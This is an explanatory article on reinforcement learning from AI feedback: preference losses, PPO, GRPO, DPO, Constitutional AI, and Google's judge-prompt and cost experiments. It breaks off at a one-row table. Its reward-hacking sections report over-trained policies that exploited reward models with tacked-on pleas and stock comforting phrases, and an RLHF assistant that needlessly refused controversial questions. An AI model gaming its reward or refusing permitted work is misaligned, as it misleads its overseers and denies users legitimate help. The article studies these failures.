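# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: replacing the human labeller with a language-model judge

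## The training pipeline and the step the judge takes over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the answers instead, following written criteria, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

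Comparisons are useful because people can usually recognise the better of two attempts at a summary or a tactful refusal, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

### One prompt through three stages

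In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. One post used to evaluate the models was written by a 20-year-old woman with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, and now has no shifts with that boss for the week. The boss often says employees should be scared of her, and the woman wants to know how to make amends. Posts used for training go through the steps described below.

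The pipeline starts with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its summary of the post was "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." The summary was accurate but nearly useless, and labellers gave it 2 out of 7.

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues the next-token training on example answers. The examples here were summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, from a filtered set of about 123,000 posts. The resulting model is the SFT baseline. Its summary of the post about the boss got the main fact wrong. It described the woman as scheduled "for the wrong week", when she had no shifts at all. Labellers gave it a 3. Stiennon and colleagues trace such failures partly to the training objective, which treats an invented fact the same as a poor choice of synonym. The objective also rewards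 imitation of every example, including the bad ones.

**Reward modelling** brings in the comparisons. A labeller reads the post and two summaries and says which is better, and that verdict is a preference label. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT baseline with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training adjusts it to make this loss small:

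loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula treats σ of the difference in scores as the probability that a labeller picks the first answer, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the labeller preferred the summary with the right fact about the shifts to the one with the wrong week, and the reward model gives them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Each training step lowers the loss by raising the preferred summary's score and lowering the rejected one's.

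The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their finished model's scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero.

**Reinforcement learning** then trains the policy, which begins as another copy of the SFT baseline. The policy receives a post and writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. No human labels enter at this stage. The objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as standard, is to maximise

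average of r(x, y) − β · KL( policy ‖ SFT baseline )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for answers have moved from those of the SFT baseline, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the baseline's. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If their policy were a thousand times as likely as the baseline to write a certain summary, that summary would lose about 0.35 points of reward.

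The penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are meaningful.

After this stage, the policy's summary of the post correctly said that the woman forgot to hand over her schedule and got no shifts that week. Labellers gave it 5 out of 7, compared with 6 for the summary by the post's own author. Across the dataset, the largest policy trained with human feedback earned a perfect 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT baseline of the same size. The policies trained with human feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap in preference.

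In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same three stages, previously applied to summaries, to train InstructGPT to follow general requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

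### Reward hacking

The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced it by training policies against an early reward model with varying KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training labellers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One summary of a post about wanting to learn gymnastics read "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and many others ended with some version of "pls halp".

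The pleading probably came from the data. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, where asking for advice is normal. It is not normal on a forum for embarrassing stories. Yet on posts from that forum, in about two cases out of three, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project still scored a good summary higher with a needless "What should I do?" added. Such a small error does little harm while the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters once a policy trains against the scores, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot guarantee a good policy. The labels in this case were human, so replacing the labellers does not introduce the problem, though it may change which errors the policy exploits.

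### Four ways to train the policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the tokens the policy chose, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the score cannot be backpropagated through it as errors are in ordinary training. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, makes each token in an answer more likely if the answer scores higher than expected, and less likely if it scores lower. The expected score can come from a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the Google study behind most of the cases below, used REINFORCE with a value model for its simplicity. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both OpenAI projects used, also compares the new probabilities with those before the update and clips the ratio, so that no single batch of answers can change the policy abruptly.

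Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the value model, which is typically as large as the policy. The policy generates several answers to each prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four receive the same reward, the rewards don't distinguish better answers from worse ones, and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty.

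Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning together. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and show that its best policy has an exact form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

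loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigns to it. Training then needs only a stored set of preference pairs, and the mathematics is the same whether a person or a machine chose the preferred answers.

### The judge and the step it takes over

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers. Its prompt contains the criteria (the rubric), the original request and the answer or answers to judge. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10.

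A pairwise verdict has the same form as a human preference label, so it can be used directly to train a reward model or to run DPO, but it can depend on which answer came first in the prompt. A pointwise score can be used directly as the reward, provided that a 7 represents about the same quality from one answer to the next.

Judges also evaluate finished models, and Liu and colleagues note that many current benchmarks rely on them partly or wholly. The two uses should be kept separate, because a policy trained on one judge's preferences has an advantage when the same judge evaluates it.

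RLAIF changes one step of the pipeline, in the second stage, where a human labeller reads two answers and picks one. In canonical RLAIF, a language-model judge picks instead, a reward model trains on the judge's labels, and the policy trains against that reward model as before. Direct RLAIF also changes the third stage, using the judge's score as the reward. People still choose the prompts and write the rubric, and the judge may have been trained on human feedback.

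The most obvious reason to replace human labellers was cost. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeller hours, plus paid training, a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Another reason was speed, because a policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on as the policy improves, and organising a new round of human labelling is slow.

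Disagreement between human annotators is another reason to replace them with a model judge. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among their contractors. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% in the summarisation project, but it tripled the labelling for each pair, and the team usually used one label.

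A single judge with a fixed rubric may remove disagreement caused by labellers' careless mistakes. But some disagreement arises because people want different things from an answer. Replacing forty contractors with one judge makes the dataset more consistent without settling whose preferences it should represent. Liu and colleagues describe the change as replacing the probability of a human choice with an AI proxy. It then matters how closely the proxy matches people and how its biases affect the policy.

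### Preferences, demonstrations and automatic checks

Writers often confuse RLAIF with other uses of AI-generated training signals. An AI preference label records which of two answers a judge favoured, and the policy need not imitate either answer. Supervised fine-tuning uses AI-written demonstrations, which the policy learns to imitate. The confusion is understandable because Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that made AI feedback well known, uses both. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the rewritten answers become fine-tuning examples. An AI evaluator then chooses between pairs of answers.

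In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, rather than a human or language model, scores the policy's answer by comparing it with a known solution or running its code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical rule, giving a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise, and trains the policy with GRPO. Because the check involves no opinion about quality, the policy is less able to gain reward through flattery. This also confines the method to tasks like mathematics and programming, since the program cannot determine which of two summaries is better.

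The nine cases below begin with Anthropic's first harmlessness labels in 2022, then cover how judges are prompted and tested, and end with policies trained against a judge for a long time. Most are experiments that change one part of the pipeline and measure the effect. Many come from Lee and colleagues, who used the same training procedure for human and AI labels and had people assess the results. Their models date from 2023, so the cases also include work from 2025 and 2026.

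## Anthropic's harmlessness labels of 2022

Anthropic was the first developer to train a large assistant on preference labels from a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained policies of up to 52 billion parameters to handle harmful requests, without human labels for which of two answers was less harmful. The method takes its name from its constitution, a short list of written principles. The term RLAIF also comes from this project, where it referred to the second of two phases.

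The team wanted to fix the evasiveness that human labels had caused in an earlier assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had trained that assistant on human comparisons earlier that year, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, so the assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The team now wanted an assistant that refuses such requests and explains why. With written principles, they could also change the training goal more quickly, by editing a sentence and running the labelling again.

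The plan depended on whether a language model can recognise the less harmful answer. The researchers tested this on 438 pairs of answers that they had ranked themselves, about half of them new and deliberately subtle. They put each pair to pretrained models as a multiple-choice question. Larger models did better, and they improved further when they wrote out some reasoning first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The test measured agreement with the researchers, and a wider public might have ranked some pairs differently.

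### Revised answers as a starting point

The first phase produced the policy that the second phase trained further. It began with a model that Anthropic had trained only on human helpfulness labels, so it would help with almost anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then prompted the same model to list what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite it. The rewritten answer advised against getting into the wifi because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.

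The model criticised and revised its response to each of 182,831 prompts four times. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

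### A multiple-choice question with a random principle

In the second phase, the fine-tuned policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model judged them. The judge's prompt began with a few solved examples to show the format, followed by the conversation, one principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:".

In this version, the researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text and rescaled them to sum to one, so the judge did not have to write anything. If the judge gave (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.10, with the remainder spread over other continuations, the label would be 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B).

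These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 1 and 0. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that options it gives a 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. Its probabilities came reasonably close to this standard on the 438 test pairs. A soft label therefore preserves how slight a preference is, while a hard label would record it as a certainty.

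For each pair, the researchers drew the principle at random from a list of 16. One principle was to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and another used Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as models. Others concerned racism and sexism, illegal activity, or suitability for families. Three of the 16 also included a warning against answers that were preachy, condescending or overly reactive. The researchers said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and many of them overlap.

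The team had the impression that drawing from the whole list gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout, but gave no measurement. With a random draw, the quirks of any one wording affect only some of the labels. The draw also ignores the prompt, so the judge might have to compare two answers about tax fraud by how family-friendly they are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) therefore classes Constitutional AI among the methods that use fixed criteria for all inputs, unlike later methods, which write criteria for each prompt.

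In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles for its assistant, Claude, with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Claude uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Reasoning, and the clamp at 40 to 60 per cent

In a variant of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The team switched from the pretrained model to the one trained on human helpfulness labels, which reasoned better, and prompted it with "Let's think step-by-step". The researchers also added reasoning they had written themselves to the solved examples. One example was about the weakest points of the human body. Both answers listed the eyes, throat, groin, knees and solar plexus, but one also described how to attack them. In their reasoning, the researchers preferred the other answer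 because it was factual without needless detail.

This variant made the soft labels overconfident. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, as in "Therefore, option (B) is the best response". After that sentence, (B) is almost the only sensible continuation, so its probability is close to 1 even when the two answers were almost equally good. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the same concentration of probability on one answer in newer judges, including GPT-4o, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

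The reward model's loss shows why such labels matter. With a soft label, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

where p is the label for answer (A) and d is the reward model's score for (A) minus its score for (B). The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, which means d = log( p / (1 − p) ). A label of 0.75 thus calls for a score gap of about 1.1, and a label of 0.99 for a gap of about 4.6. With a label of exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no gap is large enough.

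Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, raising any below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6. This limited the score gap that a label could imply to about 0.41. They also tried limits of 0.2 and 0.8, which helped slightly, but 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. Without a clamp, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. This may be because larger score gaps increase the reward a policy gains from pushing an answer further in the favoured direction, which makes the KL penalty weaker by comparison.

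Because nearly all the probabilities started close to 0 or 1, the clamp moved nearly all the labels to 0.4 or 0.6. The labels still showed which answer the judge preferred, but no longer how strongly. The researchers could have recovered that information by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results, so that four verdicts out of five for (B) would give a label of about 0.8. They did average five samples on the 438 test pairs, which improved accuracy slightly, but doing the same for the training labels would have meant running the judge several times on each of more than 180,000 pairs.

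### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and the team kept using human comparisons for helpfulness. It trained a single reward model on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 from the judge, so about 57% of the reward model's training data came from AI. Reinforcement learning then ran the same way as with human feedback, on the existing prompts and nearly a million more that a model had generated.

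An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless, and a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels might have favoured it. Adding human labels for helpfulness lowered the reward for such answers, but it also meant the experiment could not show how a policy behaves when all its feedback comes from a judge.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers evaluated the finished policies in open-ended conversations, picking the better of two models' answers to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The team converted these into Elo scores, which are ratings borrowed from chess in which only the differences between scores have meaning.

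The policies trained with AI labels scored as more harmless than the self-revised policy they started from. They also scored as more harmless than two policies trained with human feedback, one on helpfulness labels alone and one on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At any given level of helpfulness, the AI-labelled policies were less harmful. The variant with reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the variant without.

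The policies trained with AI harmlessness labels were also hardly ever evasive. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". The AI-labelled policy described racial bias in arrests, charges, sentencing and access to legal defence.

The policies differed in more than the source of their labels, so these results do not show that AI labels are better than human ones. The AI-labelled policies began reinforcement learning from the self-revised model, while the human-feedback policies began from a plain pretrained model. The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. When the human harmlessness labels were collected, workers chose the less harmful answer, and so often favoured a refusal. In the final evaluation, workers had instructions to prefer the less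 evasive of two equally harmless answers, which penalised the policy trained on the older labels for the evasiveness it had learned from them.

Anthropic also trained a model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. On this scale, the policy trained on human harmlessness labels became steadily less harmful during training, as did the policies trained on AI labels. But its Elo score for harmlessness fell late in training, which the researchers attributed to growing evasiveness. They cautioned that ratings on the absolute scale may not be well calibrated because workers use it differently.

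### Over-training

Policies trained on AI labels began to hack the reward when training went on too long. Some answers became too harsh towards the user, and many ended with stock comforting phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly answered no, explained why, and added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". Like the pleas for help at the end of OpenAI's over-trained summaries, such phrases presumably received more reward than they should have.

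Rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did drawing from many principles and using soft or clamped labels. Some answers were still accusatory. In one sample that Bai and colleagues published, the reply to "Can you trust Asians?" rejects the stereotype, then tells the user to "become an equal opportunity employer" and suggests therapy.

The comforting tone is hard to trace to one part of the method. The judge's principles favoured friendly and thoughtful answers, but one of the instructions in the earlier self-revision phase was to write like a caring friend or therapist, so the policy may have learned the tone before it received any AI preference labels.

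### Constitutional AI and plain RLAIF

A later replication shows how self-revision can introduce flaws of its own into a policy. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied both phases to Llama 3-8B, a much smaller open model, with GPT-4o as the judge and DPO as the training method. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also tended to repeat its polite closing lines. Zhang traced this to the first phase, where many of the revised answers contained strings of repeated emojis. On this account, the preference labels, which came later, did not cause the repetition. The baseline had gone through neither phase, so the safety gain could have come from either one.

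Zhang uses Constitutional AI and RLAIF as two names for the same thing, which is common but misleading. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats Constitutional AI as a variant of RLAIF in which explicit principles guide the feedback. But explicit principles don't distinguish the two well, because other judges also work from written criteria. A clearer difference, also given in the survey, is that criticism and revision change the form of supervision.

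Lee and colleagues point out that the Anthropic project never directly compared human with AI feedback. It combined AI labels with self-revision and human helpfulness labels, so its results don't show whether AI labels can replace human ones. Answering that question requires plain RLAIF, which omits the self-revision phase and trains the reward model without human preference labels. Lee and colleagues used this version for their comparison with human labels. Its judge is an off-the-shelf model, meaning one trained for general use and not fine-tuned for the task.

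## Labelling Reddit summaries: prompt, rubric and soft label

Lee and colleagues had a language model choose the better summary in each of about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's summarisation project. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, the largest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 that they tried. It had learned to follow instructions from examples, without reinforcement learning. It also labelled pairs of assistant replies from Anthropic's human-preference data, one set for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Humans had already judged all these pairs, so the researchers could check the model's choices against the human ones and see which prompts increased agreement.

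### The four parts of the prompt

The labelling prompt has four parts, in this order:

1. The preamble describes the task and may give criteria.
2. Optional worked examples each show a post, two summaries and the right verdict.
3. The sample is the post and the two summaries that need a verdict, marked "Summary 1" and "Summary 2".
4. The ending is the text "Preferred Summary=".

The preamble asks for a 1 or a 2 and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token is by far most likely to be one of those two digits.

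One worked example uses a post about the end of a four-year best friendship. In the first summary, the poster asks whether to wish the friend a happy birthday. The second summary is long-winded and wrongly states that the poster broke a period of no contact. The example ends with "Preferred Summary=1", the format the judge should follow for the next pair.

### From two log-probabilities to a soft label

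Like Anthropic's team, the researchers took the verdict from the judge's next-token probabilities, here for "1" and "2". The softmax function turns the two log-probabilities, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, into a soft label:

p₁ = exp(ℓ₁) / ( exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) )

Suppose the log-probability is −0.4 for "1" and −1.3 for "2". Exponentiating gives probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.27, and the remaining 0.06 is the total probability of all other tokens. Dividing these two probabilities by their sum, 0.94, gives a soft label of about 0.71 for the first summary and 0.29 for the second.

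With this label, the loss used in Anthropic's project is lowest at a score gap of about 0.9, which is also the difference between the two log-probabilities. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the judge's odds. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. They had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the two labels, so the score gap matches the log-probability difference exactly only when the label comes from a single order.

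A hard label would record this verdict as 1 and 0, the same as it would record a verdict with log-probabilities of −0.01 and −4.6, where the judge gives a 99% probability to the first summary. The team could also have had the judge write a sentence such as "The first response is better" and extracted the choice from that. They preferred the token probabilities because these were simple to obtain and kept more information.

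### How the team measured agreement

Labeller agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge favours the answer that the human annotator picked. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

agreement = (1/D) · Σᵢ 1[ argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ ]

D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability the judge gives to answer j of pair i, and hᵢ is the answer the human picked. The argmax selects the answer with the higher probability, and the bracket equals 1 if that matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the judge might give the first answer in four pairs probabilities of 0.71, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.90, while the human picks the first, second, second and first. They differ only on the second pair, so agreement is 75%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

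The agreement measure converts every soft label into a hard one before counting. A wrong label at 0.55 counts the same as a wrong label at 0.99, so agreement does not measure whether the probabilities are reliable enough to train the reward model on.

The team calculated agreement on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which OpenAI's labellers had been confident, meaning those marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point preference scale. This removed the close comparisons, on which a judge and a person are most likely to differ. The dialogue tasks had no such filter, so higher agreement on summaries does not mean that the judge was better at them.

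### One line of instructions against a full rubric

The "Base" preamble for summaries casts the model as an expert rater and asks it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. It leaves the meaning of "better" to the model. The "Detailed" preamble is a rubric of several paragraphs. It first describes a good summary as a shorter text with the essence and purpose of the original, and then explains four criteria:

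- **Coherence:** the summary is easy to understand on its own. Being understandable matters more than perfect grammar.
- **Accuracy:** its facts match the post, and it does not mix people up or mislead.
- **Coverage:** it includes the information a reader needs to understand the situation, and keeps the post's purpose, such as asking for advice.
- **Overall quality:** this takes in the other three and anything else the rater finds important. A summary that is hard to improve is a good one.

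Most of this text comes almost word for word from the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers who scored single summaries from 1 to 7. The Google team dropped the descriptions of individual scores, one of which capped accuracy at 5 for a summary with any statement, however small, that the post did not support.

The labellers whose pairwise verdicts the judge had to match used a different list: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the items near the top. They also had a worked comparison and were told that they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. The opening of the Detailed rubric comes from this list, but the rubric's four criteria omit concision and style. The rubric also has no rule for choosing between an accurate summary with gaps and a fuller one with a mistake.

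The table gives PaLM 2 Large's agreement with the human annotators for each preamble, with and without worked examples.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
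| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | not given | not given |

Without examples in the prompt, the rubric raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, a net gain of 40 to 50 pairs in a sample of this size. Agreement on helpfulness fell by 0.2 points, or fewer than ten pairs, which could easily be chance. Agreement on harmlessness rose by 0.7 points without examples, but with one or two examples the Base preamble did slightly better.

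Lee and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions help more with summarisation because it is the more complex task, while helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp. Another possible reason is that the summary rubric came from the project that produced the human labels. It may have helped the judge more by describing what OpenAI had asked its labellers to look for than by describing good summaries in general.

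The gain was small partly because PaLM 2 Large could already judge summaries reasonably well without the rubric. A rubric can help or hurt much more when the prompts vary widely and a model writes the criteria for each one. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this at Meta on about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o matched 67.1% of them without a rubric. It matched only 55.2% with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone, but 73.7% after a process that split up broad criteria and removed misleading or overlapping ones. Lee and colleagues could use one human-written rubric for every post because every post called for the same kind of answer.

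### Why worked examples mostly hurt

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered agreement on summaries and, in most cases, on helpfulness. This surprised the researchers because such examples usually help language models with unfamiliar tasks. Agreement on summaries was 69.8% with eight examples and the Detailed rubric, compared with 76.1% with the one-line preamble alone. All the prompts fitted within the model's input limit, so truncation did not cause the drop.

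To check whether poorly chosen examples were to blame, the team ran the Base prompt with one example ten times, using a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge already understood the task well enough, and that the examples were unhelpful or distracting.

Harmlessness was the exception. With the Base preamble, two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%, perhaps partly because the prompt's wording was ambiguous. It asked the judge to choose the *more harmful* response but ended with "Preferred Response=", and a model could reasonably take "preferred" to mean safer. The examples show that it means more harmful here. In one of them, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the "preferred" response explains how. If the judge follows that usage, the pipeline can reverse its verdicts to find the safer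 answers. The team did not test this explanation, and the examples may also have shown the judge where human annotators drew the line on harm.

For each task, the researchers generated the training labels with the prompt that had the highest agreement with human verdicts. For harmlessness, this was the Base preamble with two examples. Because this choice relied on thousands of existing human verdicts, people had some influence on the AI labels, even though the AI-labelled training set contained no human labels.

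### Is 78% better than a person?

The best prompt for summaries combined the Detailed rubric with a request to reason before choosing, and reached 78.0%. Lee and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 73–77% for agreement among human annotators, and conclude that the judge did well in absolute terms. The figures do not support the stronger claim that it is better than a human labeller.

The human figures come from different and probably harder pairs. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, and 73% among the researchers themselves, on pairs in which the same 1.3-billion-parameter model had written both summaries. They left out pairs where someone was indifferent, but otherwise ignored how confident the labellers were. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65%, for two summaries sampled from one reinforcement-learning policy, to about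 80%, when one summary came from the SFT baseline and the other from the post's author, which is a much wider range than the gap between 77% and 78%.

OpenAI's confidence filter allows a closer comparison between human labellers and the judge. To choose between reward models, OpenAI set a confidence threshold for each labeller so that verdicts above it would agree with the researchers' about 80% of the time. Google followed that procedure but used the same threshold for every labeller. If the two filters selected similar pairs, a human labeller would have scored about 80% on Google's test, slightly more than the judge.

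The judge's accuracy is hard to infer from its 78% agreement with human labellers without knowing how often the labellers agree with each other. Suppose each pair has a truly better summary, a labeller picks it 85% of the time, and raters, including the judge, make mistakes independently. Two labellers then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75% of pairs, and a judge that agrees with a labeller on 78% must be right about 90% of the time, more often than the labeller. But if labellers are right on 95% of the pairs they feel sure about, two of them agree on about 91% of those pairs, and a judge with the same 78% agreement is right only about 81% of the time.

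Real raters' mistakes are not independent either. For example, human labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and a judge with the same habit would agree with them more often without judging any better. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge could predict people's choices.

### Smaller judges and the effect on the policy

Agreement on summaries fell quickly with the size of the judge:

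| Judge | Labeller agreement |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the smallest judge's advantage over chance was less than half the largest one's. Lee and colleagues attributed this to weaker general ability and perhaps to position bias, which was much stronger in the smallest model. They expected even larger judges to do better. A large judge is also practical in canonical RLAIF because it labels each pair once, before reinforcement learning starts.

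To test whether higher label agreement leads to a better policy, the team trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the labelling prompt. One used labels from the Base preamble, with 76.1% agreement, and the other from the best prompt, with 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. A gain of about two points in agreement may therefore improve the policy noticeably, though this is a single comparison and the prompts differed in both rubric and reasoning.

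The reward model trained on the Base labels was nevertheless more accurate, matching 77.9% of a held-out set of human preferences, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the better labels. Choosing the labelling prompt by reward-model accuracy would therefore have led to the worse policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

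### The cost of a label

The estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones comes from a short calculation with 2023 prices. The best prompt was 830 tokens long on average, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4, whose price the team used although PaLM 2 did the judging, cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. With both orders, one label cost

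2 × ( 830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000 ) ≈ $0.057

or about $0.06. For the human price, the team used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to $0.67.

Lee and colleagues say that the comparison omits the cost of training annotators, the price difference between experts and crowdworkers, and the work of setting up the AI labelling. It also counts only one reading of the prompt for each order of the summaries, but the judge reads the prompt twice per order, first to write the reasoning and then, with the reasoning attached, to give the probabilities of "1" and "2". If the provider charged in full for both readings, a label would cost about $0.11, a sixth of the human price.

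Prices have since fallen a long way. OpenAI now charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model. When OpenAI released Sol and the cheaper Luna in September, both cost half as much as their predecessors or less, as Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol has the same price as GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from a price tracker. The original calculation, with the same token counts and today's prices, gives these results:

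| Labeller | One label | 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, 2023 | $0.67 | $62,000 |
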